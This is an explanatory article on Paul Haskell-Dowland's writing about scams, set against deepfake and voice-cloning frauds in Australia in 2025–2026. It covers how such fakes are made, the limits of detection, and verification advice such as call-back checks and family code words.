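# Paul Haskell-Dowland on deepfakes, voice cloning and AI-driven scams

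## Who Paul Haskell-Dowland is and how he explains scams

Paul Haskell-Dowland is Professor of Cyber Security Practice at Edith Cowan University (ECU) in Perth, Western Australia, where he is also Associate Dean for Computing and Security. Most Australians who know of him probably do so from the news, where he explains cyber threats to the public. He has also written several articles on scams for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers and whose articles other outlets may republish. No public statement by him has come to light on deepfakes (video, images or audio made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not) or on voice cloning (using AI to produce new speech in a person's voice from a recording of it), although he often speaks on radio and television and may well have made one there. His articles give a general account of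 why people fall for scams, and one can test that account against the frauds of 2025 and 2026.

His research prepared him for part of this subject. He earned his doctorate at the University of Plymouth in England in 2004 with a thesis on user authentication, which is how a computer system checks that people are who they claim to be. His publications listed by CSCAN, a security research centre, include work on recognising people by their typing rhythm, their walk and the shape of their ears, and on passwords made of pictures. Others deal with security awareness, including a paper on the quality of the password advice people get. All this is close to the problem of impersonation. Someone who recognises a daughter's voice on the phone is authenticating her by ear, and a criminal with a cloned voice is attacking that check. He has less claim to expertise in telling synthetic video or speech from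 the real thing, since none of the journal and conference papers on CSCAN's list deals with it.

Haskell-Dowland was among The Conversation's ten most-read authors in Australia and New Zealand in 2021, according to his author profile on the site, *Paul Haskell-Dowland*. By October 2025, Scimex's profile for journalists, *Professor Paul Haskell-Dowland*, listed his readership on The Conversation as more than four million. These figures don't measure how many readers changed what they do.

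### How criminals make a deepfake or clone a voice

The older way of swapping faces in a video starts with many pictures of two people. A programmer uses them to train a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to examples, in two parts. The encoder reduces each picture of a face to a short list of numbers that preserves the expression, the angle of the head and the lighting. The decoder rebuilds a face from those numbers, and each person has a separate decoder. To swap the faces, the forger encodes a frame showing person A and rebuilds it with person B's decoder, which produces B's face with A's expression. The software does this for every frame, blends the edges and matches the skin tone.

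Newer programs need far less, only a picture or two to supply the identity, because their developers have already trained them on very many faces. *Cybersecurity top tips*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, includes a face swap of Jennifer Aniston that researchers made with a source image of Nicole Kidman.

Leaving the picture mostly unchanged takes even less work. The forger lays new audio over genuine footage and, if the result has to stand up to a closer look, uses software to redraw the mouth to fit the words. *How to Protect Your Family From Deepfakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes one such case, which the Australian financial regulator, ASIC, warned about on 17 August 2026. Scammers had put a synthetic voice on real footage of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, so that he appeared to promote a fake trading platform called AUFIRST as a government "tax dividend". Such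 videos work partly because nearly everything the viewer sees is authentic.

Voice cloning also relies on a speech model that a developer has already trained on recordings of thousands of people, so that it learns how speech in general sounds. The criminal then supplies a short recording of one person, which the software converts into a list of numbers describing that speaker's distinctive traits, such as pitch, timbre and accent. Next the criminal types a sentence, and the model predicts, moment by moment, how it would sound in that voice and turns the result into audio. Some programs take live speech instead of typed text, so the criminal talks into a microphone and the victim hears somebody else's voice.

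Estimates of how much recording this takes vary widely. Consumer Protection WA's *Commissioner's Blog* puts it at less than a minute of speech, plus a few photos for a realistic video. Crime Stoppers Victoria's *The Deepfake Dilemma* warns that a few seconds from a TikTok clip or a voicemail greeting can sometimes be enough, and Illingworth puts it at three seconds. By any of these estimates, anyone who has posted a video of themselves talking has probably published enough.

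### His articles on scams, 2021 to 2023

The first of the four articles, *‘We have filed a case under your name’*, came out in June 2021, just before the end of the Australian financial year, when most people have to think about their tax. In it, Haskell-Dowland and Nathalie Collins, who was an academic director at ECU, explain why criminals like to pose as the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). Nearly every adult has to deal with the tax office at some point, so a message from it isn't surprising. In June people are also short of time, working to a deadline and aware that the law can punish them. An email or call about tax therefore has what Haskell-Dowland and Collins call "an air of legitimacy", and fear of a fine makes people hurry.

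Haskell-Dowland and Collins argued that scammers use the same emotional triggers as advertisers. Chasing a bargain makes people feel clever, and that feeling is hard to resist whether or not the bargain exists. Criminals count on this feeling, or the one a threat provokes, to get past a person's judgement. The two authors assert this without testing it, and their picture of a "rational brain" that emotion can bypass is a loose one, but their practical advice does not depend on the psychology being exact. They recommend pausing to take a breath, count to five, and ask who sent the message and what the sender wants, then contacting the tax office through its own published details.

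They also listed signs of a scam that don't depend on how the caller sounds. The ATO does ring and text people, but it never plays them a recorded message, asks for money to cancel an arrest warrant or threatens to revoke a tax file number. To show the scale of the problem, they cited an estimate from the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, that people lost A$851 million to scams of all kinds in 2020, and they noted that many victims never report a loss.

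Three months later, Vasileiou and Haskell-Dowland wrote about the missed-parcel texts that were then flooding Australian phones. *Being bombarded with delivery and post office text scams* explained in more detail how the scams worked. It said that emails cost criminals less to send, but email services filter out many of them, and phones at that time had no comparable protection against texts. Scammers worked through numbers in sequence from a starting point such as 0400 000 000, picked them at random, or bought stolen lists. Because they wanted the recipient to tap a link, not reply, they could put any number in the sender field, or just the name "DHL". This made blocking ineffective, because it only works if the scammer uses the same number again. A republished copy in Startup Daily, *If you’re being bombarded with scam delivery messages*, keeps a photo caption describing a bulk sender that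 can send 230,400 texts an hour.

Their main example was Flubot, a malicious program for Android phones that had reached Australia from Europe the month before. The text told people to install an app to rebook a delivery or hear a voicemail. Once installed, the app covered the login screen of the owner's real banking app with a fake page, which sent the login details to the criminals' servers the next time the owner signed in.

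The figures are for text scams reported to Scamwatch, the ACCC's reporting service:

| | 2020, whole year | 2021, to August |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 32,337 | 39,531 |
| Reported losses | A$3,091,790 | A$5,889,596 |
| Loss per report | about A$96 | about A$149 |

Vasileiou and Haskell-Dowland were most concerned about the last row, and took the rise as a sign that each scam was doing more damage. They may be right, but the average includes reports from people who lost nothing, and it would also rise if a larger share of those who reported had lost money, or if a few had lost a great deal.

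They listed the same techniques as in June, with different surface details: the sender claims authority, sets a time limit, and offers a prize or threatens a penalty. They advised readers not to click the link and to contact the organisation directly. They also suggested paying attention to tone, since real organisations rarely text in language that is overly casual, hostile or threatening. The advice about tone has aged worse than anything else in the two articles. Westpac recalls in *The next scam won’t look like a scam* (2026) that people could once catch the "Hey Mum" text, in which a stranger poses as the victim's child, by its spelling and grammar, and warns that attentive readers are losing that advantage.

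In July 2022 he wrote "5 big trends in Australians getting scammed" on his own. The version carried by the business site SmartCompany, *Ransomware, phishing and identity theft* (Haskell-Dowland, 2022), covers the five types of scam whose value had grown most since 2020. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and phishing uses fake messages to collect passwords and card numbers. Choosing by growth shows where criminals were finding new money, though a type of scam can grow quickly from a small base and still cost the country little. The introduction to Audioboom's *Paul Haskell-Dowland* (2022), an interview with him from the same month, gives an ACCC estimate of total losses of A$2 billion in 2021, more than double the year before.

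Together, these articles amount to the claim that scams work on human nature and technology extends their reach. The doubling in 2021 fits this claim fairly well. ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022, so criminals managed that increase without the AI tools now in general use. They relied on bulk texting, false sender names and a population stuck at home ordering parcels. Flubot fits less well. The victim had to be persuaded to install the app, but the theft then needed no further persuasion. A person could be calm, sceptical and careful at every later login and still lose the money. The claim explains how criminals get in, but the technology can matter more than the victim's state of mind after that, which is presumably why Vasileiou and Haskell-Dowland also told people to keep their phones up to date.

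### What he expected AI to add

He turned to the subject of generative AI (software that produces new text, images or sound) in March 2023, days after Microsoft and Google announced that they would build it into their office programs. He wrote *Google and Microsoft are bringing AI to Word, Excel, Gmail and more* (2023) with Mohiuddin Ahmed, who was a senior lecturer in cyber security at ECU. It mostly covers what the tools would do, the biased or false text they could produce, and whether the companies would train their models on customers' documents, which both companies said they would not.

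In 2023, Ahmed and Haskell-Dowland worried that AI assistants able to read and summarise documents and emails could help criminals find particular data. A criminal might previously have had to trawl through hundreds of files or messages, but an assistant could collate the information, making it "much easier for cybercriminals to bleed victims dry". They added that the assistants seemed to be available only online, so users would have to keep more material on company servers, where a breach is more likely than on a device at home. They did not discuss the use of AI to imitate people.

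Criminals have since used it for both. According to eWeek's *AI Voice-Cloning Scams Put Australian Households and Businesses on Alert*, Scamwatch now warns of fake videos, cloned voices and messages that scammers tailor to the victim using information found online, sometimes keeping up one false identity across social media, email and phone. Ahmed and Haskell-Dowland had similar tailoring in mind, but they were thinking of private files and did not mention fake faces or voices.

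It is hard to say how much money scammers make from the imitation. Tarre (2026) reported a warning from Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne under the headline *AI voice cloning scams cost Australians AUD $25.8m*, but his text gives that figure as the loss from scam calls in the first half of 2025, and many scam calls need only a person with a script. According to Illingworth's account of the ASIC warning, reported losses to scams using Albanese and ten other public figures came to A$7.4 million, which is small beside A$2 billion, even allowing for victims who don't report their losses. Older methods are also doing well. *5 tax scams to watch out for this year*, from the Australian consumer group Choice, cites the tax office's finding that reports of emails impersonating it rose by 300% in the year to June 2025.

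The recent cases match what the 2021 articles described, at least in motive. In the United States, Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, reported on criminals who imitated a particular sheriff, relying on official authority as tax office scams do. The fake Albanese offered a windfall in the government's name. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, described a case of extreme urgency. A marketing professor told her that a familiar voice lowers people's defences. Haskell-Dowland and Collins had also drawn on marketing to explain scams five years earlier.

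His account needs amending where it uses the word "reach". A machine that sends 64 texts a second gains by volume, and nearly everyone it contacts ignores it. The kidnapping call went to one mother and used her daughter's voice. There, technology mainly made the criminals more believable, rather than helping them contact more people. It had already done so slightly in 2021, when "DHL" appeared as the sender of a scam text, but a name on a screen is weak evidence, and most people partly realise that. People have relied on the sound of their child's voice all their lives. Counting to five is still worth doing because it gives a frightened person time to think, but it helps less if they think calmly and conclude that the voice is real.

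## Judging whether a video, image or voice is fake

Someone who has stopped to think still has to decide whether the person on the screen or phone is real. Haskell-Dowland's articles don't directly help with that, but he has written a little about disinformation, which is false material people spread to deceive others, whether or not they are after money.

In July 2021 Haskell-Dowland, Roberto Musotto and Brianna O'Shea wrote *Holding the world to ransom*, which CSCAN reproduces. The groups they described included the Syrian Electronic Army, hackers who supported Bashar al-Assad's government. In 2013 the group sent a single false tweet from the official account of the Associated Press, the American news agency, and wiped billions of dollars off the stock market. The three authors attributed this to the "implicit sense of trust" most people have in what they see online.

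A reader could have studied that tweet closely and found nothing wrong, because it came from the agency's real account. They could have found out it was false by checking whether any other newsroom was reporting the same thing. That is a good reason to check the claim and its source before examining the picture.

### The claim and where it came from

In early November 2025, a pop-up advertisement on YouTube showed Western Australia's premier, Roger Cook, apparently speaking from his office. According to ABC News' *Deepfake AI ad featuring WA Premier Roger Cook prompts latest scam warning* (2025), the fake Cook told viewers that people who put in A$400 were seeing average returns of around A$19,200 in their first month, or 48 times their money. Anyone who reinvested at the same rate would have more than A$900,000 after two months and A$44 million after three. No real investment does this,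 so the offer would have been a fraud even if Cook had recorded the advertisement himself. Viewers could identify the scam from the promised return without judging whether the video was fake.

Lists of warning signs are a rougher guide, because a scam doesn't have to match every item. The NSW Government's *Celebrity deepfake investment scams online* tells people to watch for offers that promise low risk and high reward, press them to "invest now" or admit only a small group. Lane's *Roger Cook ‘very distressed’ to see himself used in AI deepfake video* reports that the Cook advertisement described itself as "endorsed by the Government and open to everyone", so it lacked the last of these signs and could have reassured someone using the list.

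The account that posted a video can also mislead. Media researchers Montaña-Niño and Thomson point out that Facebook and X now sell the "verified" badge, and one of their examples came from a verified account about five years old. A mismatch between an account and what it pretends to be is a more useful clue. In *Aussie street interviews are AI fakes*, AAP FactCheck traced a Facebook page of supposedly Australian interviews to users in Sri Lanka.

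Searching for what others have found is quick and often works. AAP FactCheck's *How to spot AI-based visual disinformation* recommends typing a short description of the image into a search engine with the words "fact check". But ASIC (2026) warns that a quick search is not enough to verify an investment, because scammers now use AI to build networks of fake websites and endorsements that show up in searches. ASIC removed more than 19,400 online scams in the 2025–26 financial year, up 182% on the year before.

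Both pieces of advice hold if the reader checks who published the pages that come up. A fact-check or a regulator's warning is good evidence against an offer, but finding enthusiastic websites or no warning at all isn't evidence that it is genuine. The state's consumer watchdog learned of the Cook advertisement from a member of the public on a Friday morning and issued its warning late that day, so anyone who saw the advertisement and searched before then would probably have found no warning.

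Disinformation lacks the easiest clues to a scam, a request for money or a promise of absurd returns. AAP, the Australian news agency, has drawn attention to fake videos that appeared during coverage of the massacre at Bondi in Sydney in December 2025. One video that circulated after the attack was an altered recording of a police chief. People want to hear from a police chief at such a moment, and almost anything the chief says about the attack will be news to them, so they can't rely on the speaker or the content seeming odd. Police usually make such statements in front of several broadcasters, so a viewer can look for the same words in another channel's footage or on the police force's own pages, and has reason for suspicion if they appear in only one version.

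Some false videos use little or no AI. In March 2026, the television programme 10 News+ traced footage of a supposed Iranian attack on Israel to the war in Ukraine in 2017 (The New Daily, 2026). Somebody had edited the old video and reposted it. The explosions were real, so looking for unnatural faces or hands would not have helped. Searching the web for a still from the video works better because it can turn up the earlier posting and its date.

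### Looking and listening for flaws

If the claim is plausible and the source unclear, the picture itself may still show whether it is fake. ABC News reported concerns that many scams like the Cook advertisement were "impossible" to discern, a word used by Trish Blake, Western Australia's Consumer Protection Commissioner. Neither ABC News nor Lane quoted Haskell-Dowland.

Blake said that people with time to watch the Cook video slowly could see that the lips did not move in time with the words and that the hands looked a bit unusual. She thought that only the best deepfakes were impossible to tell from the real thing without further technology. Cook, too, said that a close look would expose the fake, though it would seem legitimate to a casual observer. The scammers could get away with a mediocre deepfake because it popped up while people were watching something else and, as Blake noted,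 could not go back and slow it down.

Fact-checkers were still finding obvious errors in fake videos well into 2026. Lee (2026), in *Parliament House interviews are AI-generated fakes*, described many distortions and glitches in clips of Australians supposedly discussing politics in Canberra. Elmas (2026), in *Fake One Nation rally clips shared by disinformation page*, found that videos of crowds supporting One Nation, an Australian political party, contained misspelt signs and showed landscapes that did not match the real places. The street interviews from the page run in Sri Lanka showed the Sydney Opera House at the end of George Street, but AAP FactCheck used Google Maps to confirm that no such view exists.

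Fakes may still get places wrong after flaws such as odd-looking hands disappear, because making an image sharper doesn't correct its location. In December 2021, Haskell-Dowland and Jumana Abu-Khalaf wrote about a related problem, how to check claims about the size of a political rally by multiplying the density of the crowd by the area it covers. Their subject was real crowds, but anyone who can identify the place in a suspect video can measure the area on a map in the same way.

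Fact-checkers publish the fakes they can prove, and a fake without visible errors is harder to prove and less likely to arouse suspicion. These cases therefore don't show that most fakes still have visible errors. Experts miss some fakes too. Dali Kaafar, who runs the Cyber Security Hub at Macquarie University, admitted to Diaz (2026), in *Too good to be true*, that a video had tricked him a couple of months earlier.

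An obvious flaw, such as a misplaced Opera House, is therefore close to proof of a fake, but finding no flaws proves very little. Weaker signs can also make genuine material look fake. The NSW Government treats speech that is out of sync with the mouth as an indicator of a deepfake, and it often is, but a poor connection or careless editing can have the same effect on genuine video.

A voice on the phone gives people less to examine. They might notice flat intonation, missing breaths or a delay before each answer. But phone calls often remove part of the sound of a voice, so real callers also sound less like themselves. Parents who believe their daughter has been kidnapped won't expect her to speak normally, and their fear makes them hurry and explain away anything odd in the voice.

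### How well people do in tests

The best-known experiment on this question is dated, since it is from 2023 and the software has improved a great deal. Andrew Lewis and Raymond Duch of Oxford, with two co-authors, showed people five videos and warned them that at least one was altered. According to University College Oxford's *Deepfake technology*, 78% still could not spot the deepfake. The 22% success rate was hardly better than the 20% expected from picking one of the five at random.

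The 78% who failed include people who suspected the deepfake along with a genuine video, because Lewis, Duch and their colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the person picked out the deepfake and nothing else. In another experiment they gave no warning, and people who saw the deepfake were no more likely to notice anything unusual than people who saw only genuine videos. Nobody had told viewers of the Cook advertisement to expect a fake either.

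The Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest, tested more than 1,900 Australians on still images of faces, some real and some made with AI. Choice's *How to spot a deepfake video scam* reports that almost 90% had said they could spot the synthetic faces, but 42% could tell the two kinds apart. The 42% is a share of people, not of answers, so it doesn't mean they did worse than a coin toss. The gap between the two figures is more worrying than either alone, because people who trust their own eyes have little reason to check further.

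In a 2026 test by the British consumer group Which?, 70% of people misclassified at least one video. Getting every video right is a demanding standard, because a person who judges 90% of videos correctly will still make at least one mistake in a set of ten about 65% of the time. The Which? result is better evidence that most people will eventually fall for a fake than that they can't tell fakes from real videos at all.

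### What a detection tool can add

A detection tool estimates whether someone used AI to make or alter a video, image or recording. To build one, developers collect thousands of genuine and fake clips, label them, and train a neural network to separate the two. The network picks up traces that people tend to miss, such as a slight change of texture where an added face meets the original neck, or a flicker from one frame to the next. It gives each new clip a score, and the tool labels the clip as fake if the score is above a threshold chosen by the developers.

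This method may miss fakes made by newer programs, because the network learns the traces left by the programs in its training material and newer programs may leave different ones. Social media companies also compress uploaded videos, which can blur the traces or add new ones.

New England Times' *Deepfakes harder to detect spurring election concerns* (2025) reported that CSIRO researchers and an international team had warned of major flaws in deepfake detectors before the 2025 federal election. They tested 16 leading detectors and found none that could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. The fakes that the detectors missed included face swaps and entirely new faces. One detector trained on celebrities' faces did much worse with people who weren't famous. Such a tool might protect the prime minister's image fairly well but be of little use to a family checking a video of a relative.

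An invisible watermark is more dependable where there is one. Some AI companies' programs add a pattern to every image or video that people can't see but matching software can read. Lee (2026) reports in *Video of Afghan Muslim man's public toilet complaint is an AI fake* that such a watermark confirmed in March 2026 that a video of an Afghan man complaining about Australian public toilets was fake. By then the video had more than two million views. Finding a watermark is close to proof that a video or image is fake, but not finding one is only weak evidence that it's real, since a forger can choose a program that doesn't add one.

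Viewers mostly have to run these checks themselves. Abhinav Dhall of Monash University told Medianet (2025) that most social media platforms do not check whether an image, video or recording is a deepfake when somebody uploads it. Someone watching the Cook advertisement would have had trouble using a tool because a pop-up leaves no file to test.

Knowing whether a video was made with AI does not always help much. In October 2024 a video spread online in which a man accused Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for US vice-president, of abusing him when he was a student. Experts disagreed about whether the makers had used AI, but the accusation was false either way. The man whose name they had used told reporters that he was not the person in the video, and that did more to settle the matter than any analysis of the footage.

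### How far to trust the result

Even when a tool works as its developers promise, most of its warnings can be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. Somebody runs it on 1,000 clips from an ordinary social media feed, of which 20 are fake. It flags 18 of the 20 fakes and 49 of the 980 genuine clips, so only 18 of its 67 warnings, or about 27%, are right.

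The result depends heavily on how many of the clips were fake to begin with. If the user tests only clips that already look suspicious, and half of those are fake, the same tool gives very different results:

| Invented figures, 1,000 clips | 20 are fake | 500 are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 18 | 450 |
| Genuine clips flagged | 49 | 25 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 27% | 95% |
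| Fakes among the clips not flagged | 2 of 933 | 50 of 525 |

A warning is therefore far more likely to be right when there was already a reason for doubt, such as an impossible return or an account run from another country. A pass, shown in the last row, is less reliable in those cases. When the tool passes a clip from the ordinary feed, the clip is almost certainly genuine, but that was nearly as likely before the test. When it passes a suspicious clip, there is still about a one in ten chance that the clip is fake. Few people would risk their savings at those odds, and the CSIRO findings suggest that the real odds may be worse.

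A second tool helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it were just as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first tool's, about 87% of the clips from the ordinary feed that both flagged would be fakes. But developers often train their tools on the same public collections of clips, so the tools may well misclassify the same videos. Even if most of five tools give the same result, they may all be making the same error.

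Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the score a clip needs before the tool flags it, but the tool will then miss more fakes. Researchers in Haskell-Dowland's field have long faced the same trade-off. Making a system that recognises people by their typing rhythm, one of the methods he has studied, strict enough to keep out impostors can also lock out its owner on a bad day. Which error is worse depends on the use. For an unexpected investment offer, a false alarm does almost no harm, and Blake advises assuming that every such advertisement is a scam until proven otherwise. That rule would be dangerous after an attack like the one at Bondi, when a false alarm on a genuine police statement could lead people to ignore an instruction to stay away.

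## Checking who is asking before sending money

When neither careful listening nor a detection tool can establish whether a voice is real, the person answering the phone needs a check that doesn't depend on the voice. Haskell-Dowland and Ismini Vasileiou of De Montfort University in England recommended one in their November 2023 article for The Conversation, *How risky is it to give card details over the phone*.

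Businesses may legally ask for card details by phone, but those that do must follow the payment card industry's security rules, such as encrypting stored numbers and limiting who can see them. Only businesses that process large volumes of payments face mandatory regular audits, though, and on a call somebody usually has to type the number in or write it down. The rules also don't protect customers from a caller who doesn't work for the business. Vasileiou and Haskell-Dowland therefore told readers to hang up on any call they had not made themselves and ring the company using details they had verified.

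This is a call-back check, which means hanging up and ringing the supposed caller on a number already known to be theirs. A scammer can choose the voice, the story and often the number that appears on the victim's screen. But when the victim dials a number, the phone network connects the call to whoever holds it, so a convincing imitation normally makes no difference. Vasileiou and Haskell-Dowland had fake couriers and retailers in mind, but their advice needs little change to cover callers posing as relatives. They did not discuss cloned voices, although the page links to a separate article about them.

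They thought the best protection was a virtual card, a separate card number that some banks let customers create and cancel without replacing their physical card. It limits the damage even when the customer hasn't noticed anything wrong, but it doesn't protect someone who makes a bank transfer.

### A call in a daughter's voice

The family version of this scam began with the "Hi Mum" texts, which became notorious in Australia in 2022, according to CHOICE. The sender posed as the recipient's child, claiming to have lost their phone and to need money urgently. In August 2024 Consumer Protection WA expected scammers to start using AI voices. By April 2026 Westpac was reporting a sharp rise in "Hi Mum" and invoice scams that used cloned voices, faces and video calls.

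Suppose a mother in Perth answers a call from an unknown number and hears her daughter crying. The daughter says she has crashed a friend's car, her phone is broken, and she needs A$3,000 in the next ten minutes.

The mother should first end the call. This removes the time pressure and stops the caller from learning anything more from her. According to Scamwatch's *How scammers use technology and AI*, scammers use AI to adapt to a victim's responses and may offer "evidence" to meet a particular doubt, so questioning callers at length can help them. Haskell-Dowland advises hanging up on calls from companies. In *Scammers won't take a break over Christmas*, Cassandra Cross, who studies fraud at Queensland University of Technology, tells readers more generally that it is OK to hang up or walk away.

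Panic can stop people from checking who is calling. Jennifer DeStefano, an American whose daughter's voice criminals had imitated in a fake kidnapping, told a US Senate subcommittee how unnatural it is to check. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* quotes her asking how often anyone had stopped a desperate relative to check their identity, and answering "more than likely, never". Hanging up on a crying child would also be cruel if the call were real. Hanging up is easier if the family has agreed beforehand that anyone may do so and ring back, and that nobody will take offence.

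Next, the mother rings her daughter's usual number, even though the caller said the phone is broken. The NT Government's *AI voice cloning increases Hi Mum scam risk* recommends this, as does Monica Whitty, a researcher Butler (2024) interviewed for SBS News in *The scammers trying to steal our voices*. If the daughter answers from her desk, the mother knows the earlier call was a scam.

The check can fail if the criminal keeps the line open after the victim hangs up, because she may dial the right number and still reach the criminal. Friends Against Scams, a British campaign, warns that this is sometimes possible and suggests ringing back from a different phone. A criminal who has taken over the daughter's number could also answer the call, although that takes much more work than cloning a voice.

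More often, nobody will answer. The mother has been told that the phone is broken, so she may take the silence as confirmation of the story. But her daughter may just be driving or in a lecture. Whitty suggests trying to make contact in some other way. The mother could ring a flatmate, the daughter's workplace, or the friend who supposedly owns the car.

A family or workplace can agree on a code word in advance to prove identity on a call, which is useful when the usual number doesn't work. The mother can ask for it before she hangs up, or if the caller rings again. Cloning the daughter's voice doesn't give a scammer access to what she knows. Friends Against Scams recommends a code word, and so does the marketing professor whom Arshad interviewed. Haskell-Dowland and Vasileiou don't mention one in their article.

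People forget code words, particularly old ones they have never used, and a frightened daughter might well forget hers. ESET's security website, WeLiveSecurity, advises families to fall back on ringing the person's saved number, writing in an existing group chat, or asking something only the family would know. The answer must not be available online, which rules out most questions about pets and schools. A wrong answer is a reason to delay payment and keep checking, but treating it as proof of fraud could leave a real daughter without help.

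The word can also leak, and like any password, it works for anyone who hears it. CSCAN lists several papers by Haskell-Dowland on one-time passwords, which address this weakness by changing with every login, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. A family can similarly choose a new word after any call in which somebody says the old one. They should agree on it in person, because a criminal who breaks into the family's group chat could read it there. The mother should never say the word first, or give a hint if the caller claims to have forgotten it.

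Cross also advises people who are unsure to step back and talk to someone they trust. Someone who hasn't heard the crying will probably think more clearly. If a fake kidnapper orders a parent to stay on the line, that person can ring the daughter from another phone while the parent keeps the caller talking. DeStefano completely believed the voice she heard, and the scam failed only when she learned that her daughter was safe on a ski trip.

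This step doesn't help someone who is alone, and the second person may be just as frightened. Scammers also try to prevent it. In the example from Friends Against Scams, the "daughter" asks her parent not to tell anyone. A real daughter might ask this out of embarrassment, but the parent can still check with one discreet person.

If the mother has already paid, she should contact her bank at once. Vasileiou and Haskell-Dowland gave that advice for stolen card details, along with reporting the theft to the police and watching the account for unusual transactions. Blocking a card stops further payments but can't bring back a transfer. To recover one, her bank has to ask the receiving bank to hold the money, and a criminal may move it on within minutes.

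Anyone calling their bank should use the number printed on their card, because criminals impersonate banks. The Australia Today's *Premier Cook warns* (2026) reports that 20 victims in Western Australia lost A$257,819 to bank impersonation scams in 2025, an average of about A$12,900 each. One Perth resident lost A$4,541 to a convincing caller with an Australian accent who claimed to be from her bank's fraud department. Age UK's *AI scams* warns that criminals may ring a victim again, posing as police or as a company that can recover the money.

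Vasileiou and Haskell-Dowland also suggest that people whose card details have been stolen look in their banking app for ways to limit the size or type of transactions. It would be better to set these limits before a scam happens. A daily transfer limit would cap the mother's loss even if every other check failed, but only if she couldn't raise it during the call, so a delay before any increase takes effect is worth having.

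### Requests from a boss or supplier

The same checks work in a workplace, with some changes. An accounts clerk who gets a call from the "chief executive", or an invoice with new bank details, should check by ringing a number from the staff directory or an old invoice, because the number on the new invoice may belong to the criminal. Criminals can now fake video calls too, so a video call can't replace this check.

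Haskell-Dowland gave a presentation on a case of invoice fraud in November 2020, according to CSCAN's list of his talks. Three months later, he, Nathalie Collins and Jeff Volkheimer of Duke University wrote about encouraging safe behaviour at work, and argued that mocking people who do the wrong thing was unlikely to help. This matters for payment checks because a junior employee may be more afraid of annoying the boss than of losing the company's money. If the company requires a call-back and a second approval for every change of bank details, the employee can check a request without accusing anyone of being a fake.

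### Investment offers

A call-back check works only if the victim already has a trustworthy number. Someone who sees an advertisement for an unfamiliar trading platform doesn't have one and will probably search for it. The criminals ASIC warned about in August 2026 prepare for people to do this.

Criminals invent a brand, give it some unusual words or phrases, and surround it with spoof websites, fake reviews and fabricated news articles. Because nobody else uses that wording, a search for it may bring up little except the criminals' own pages. If a reader finds six sites that agree, one group may be running all of them. Their advertisements often lead to a fake news story with a celebrity endorsement and invented comments from the public. Once victims have entered their details, the criminals follow up with scripted phone calls.

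ASIC tells people to look for an Australian financial services licence but warns against a cursory check, because some scammers falsely claim to have one and others quote a real company's number or pose as that company. Investors therefore need to check that the licence holder's name and number in ASIC's registers match the business making the offer. A criminal may have copied all of these details from a real firm, so investors also need to contact the firm using details that did not come from the advertisement and ask whether it made the offer. ASIC also publishes an alert list of suspected scam companies on its Moneysmart website, though a new scam may not be on it yet.

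Receiving money back is weak evidence that an investment is real, because scammers sometimes pay small "profits" to build trust. Consumer Protection WA's *Celebrity fakes and crypto cons drive $30m loss to investment scams* (2025) describes a victim who responded to a fake celebrity video, made a small payment, and received some returns and gifts. The scammers then demanded larger and larger sums, and the victim lost more than A$10 million. The victim had time to think, but the early returns made the investment look real. Pausing before sending money therefore helps only if the person uses the time to check with somebody outside the scam.

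ASIC's count of the online scams it removed gives some idea of how many of these sites there are:

| Removed by ASIC | Year to June 2026 | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Fake investment platforms | 7,051 | up 151% |
| Phishing links | 5,476 | up 279% |
| Cryptocurrency investment scams | 3,106 | up almost 30% |
| All online scams | more than 19,400 | up 182% |

The new total, about 53 a day, is nearly triple the previous year's 6,915. ASIC's chair, Sarah Court, said the regulator had significantly stepped up its removals, which would raise the total even if the number of scams hadn't changed. Criminals can also replace a site soon after losing it.

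### How much of the loss comes from cloned voices

Cross says Australians lost more than A$2 billion to scams of all kinds in 2024 and expected a similar total for 2025. Westpac's *10 silly season scams to watch out for* (2025) gives losses of nearly A$260 million by that December, citing the National Anti-Scam Centre, the government body that runs Scamwatch. The smaller figure probably covers only losses reported to Scamwatch, while the larger one also includes those reported to banks and other agencies.

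The A$25.8 million in losses that Tarre reported for the first half of 2025 appears to cover scam calls of every kind. If so, the losses to cloned-voice calls within that count are at most that amount and could be much smaller. Victims often couldn't tell whether the voice was cloned, since a good actor on a bad line can also sound like a relative.

*Scam reports fall but losses rise* (Switzer, 2026) reports that by August 2026 fewer Australians were reporting scams, but those who did were losing more than ever. Information Age's *Australians are dodging scams but losing more money* (2026) suggests that awareness may be improving while scammers get smarter. That is plausible, though some victims may have stopped reporting. A few very large losses can also hide an improvement among everyone else. Consumer Protection WA counted 124 victims of investment scams from the start of 2024 to its 2025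 report, who together lost about A$30 million, and the person who answered the celebrity video lost a third of that.

### Who should bear the cost

All this advice leaves the work of checking to the potential victim. The name of Western Australia's new campaign, which a police detective promoted in 6PR's *‘Don’t trust, verify’* (2026), does the same. Critics object that ordinary people have to outwit professional criminals while the companies that carry the calls, show the advertisements and move the money lose very little. CHOICE found that customers of Australia's four biggest banks got back only 2 to 5% of their scam losses in the 2021–22 financial year.

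Haskell-Dowland has not placed all the responsibility on the public. In 2019 he wrote about misuse of PayID, a system that lets people receive money using a phone number or email address, under a headline calling on Australia's banks to be "more vigilant to hacking". That article was about the security of the banks' own systems, not about refunding customers who were tricked into paying.

Consumer Action's *The victims of scams should not have to pay* argues that refunds push businesses to invest in prevention, and rejects the usual objection that people will take less care if somebody else covers the loss. It cites the British bank TSB, which reports that its refund policy encouraged customers to report scams and avoided expensive complaints. TSB was describing the benefits of its own policy, which doesn't settle whether its customers became less careful. The objection is hard to believe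 for a parent who thinks her daughter is in danger, since she is unlikely to be thinking about refunds, but it is more plausible for an investment that someone considers over several weeks.

Firstlinks, an Australian investment newsletter, said that from October 2024 British banks had to refund customers whom scammers had tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 and within five days. The customer's bank can recover half of the refund from the bank that received the money. Age UK describes the duty more cautiously, saying that banks must consider a refund.

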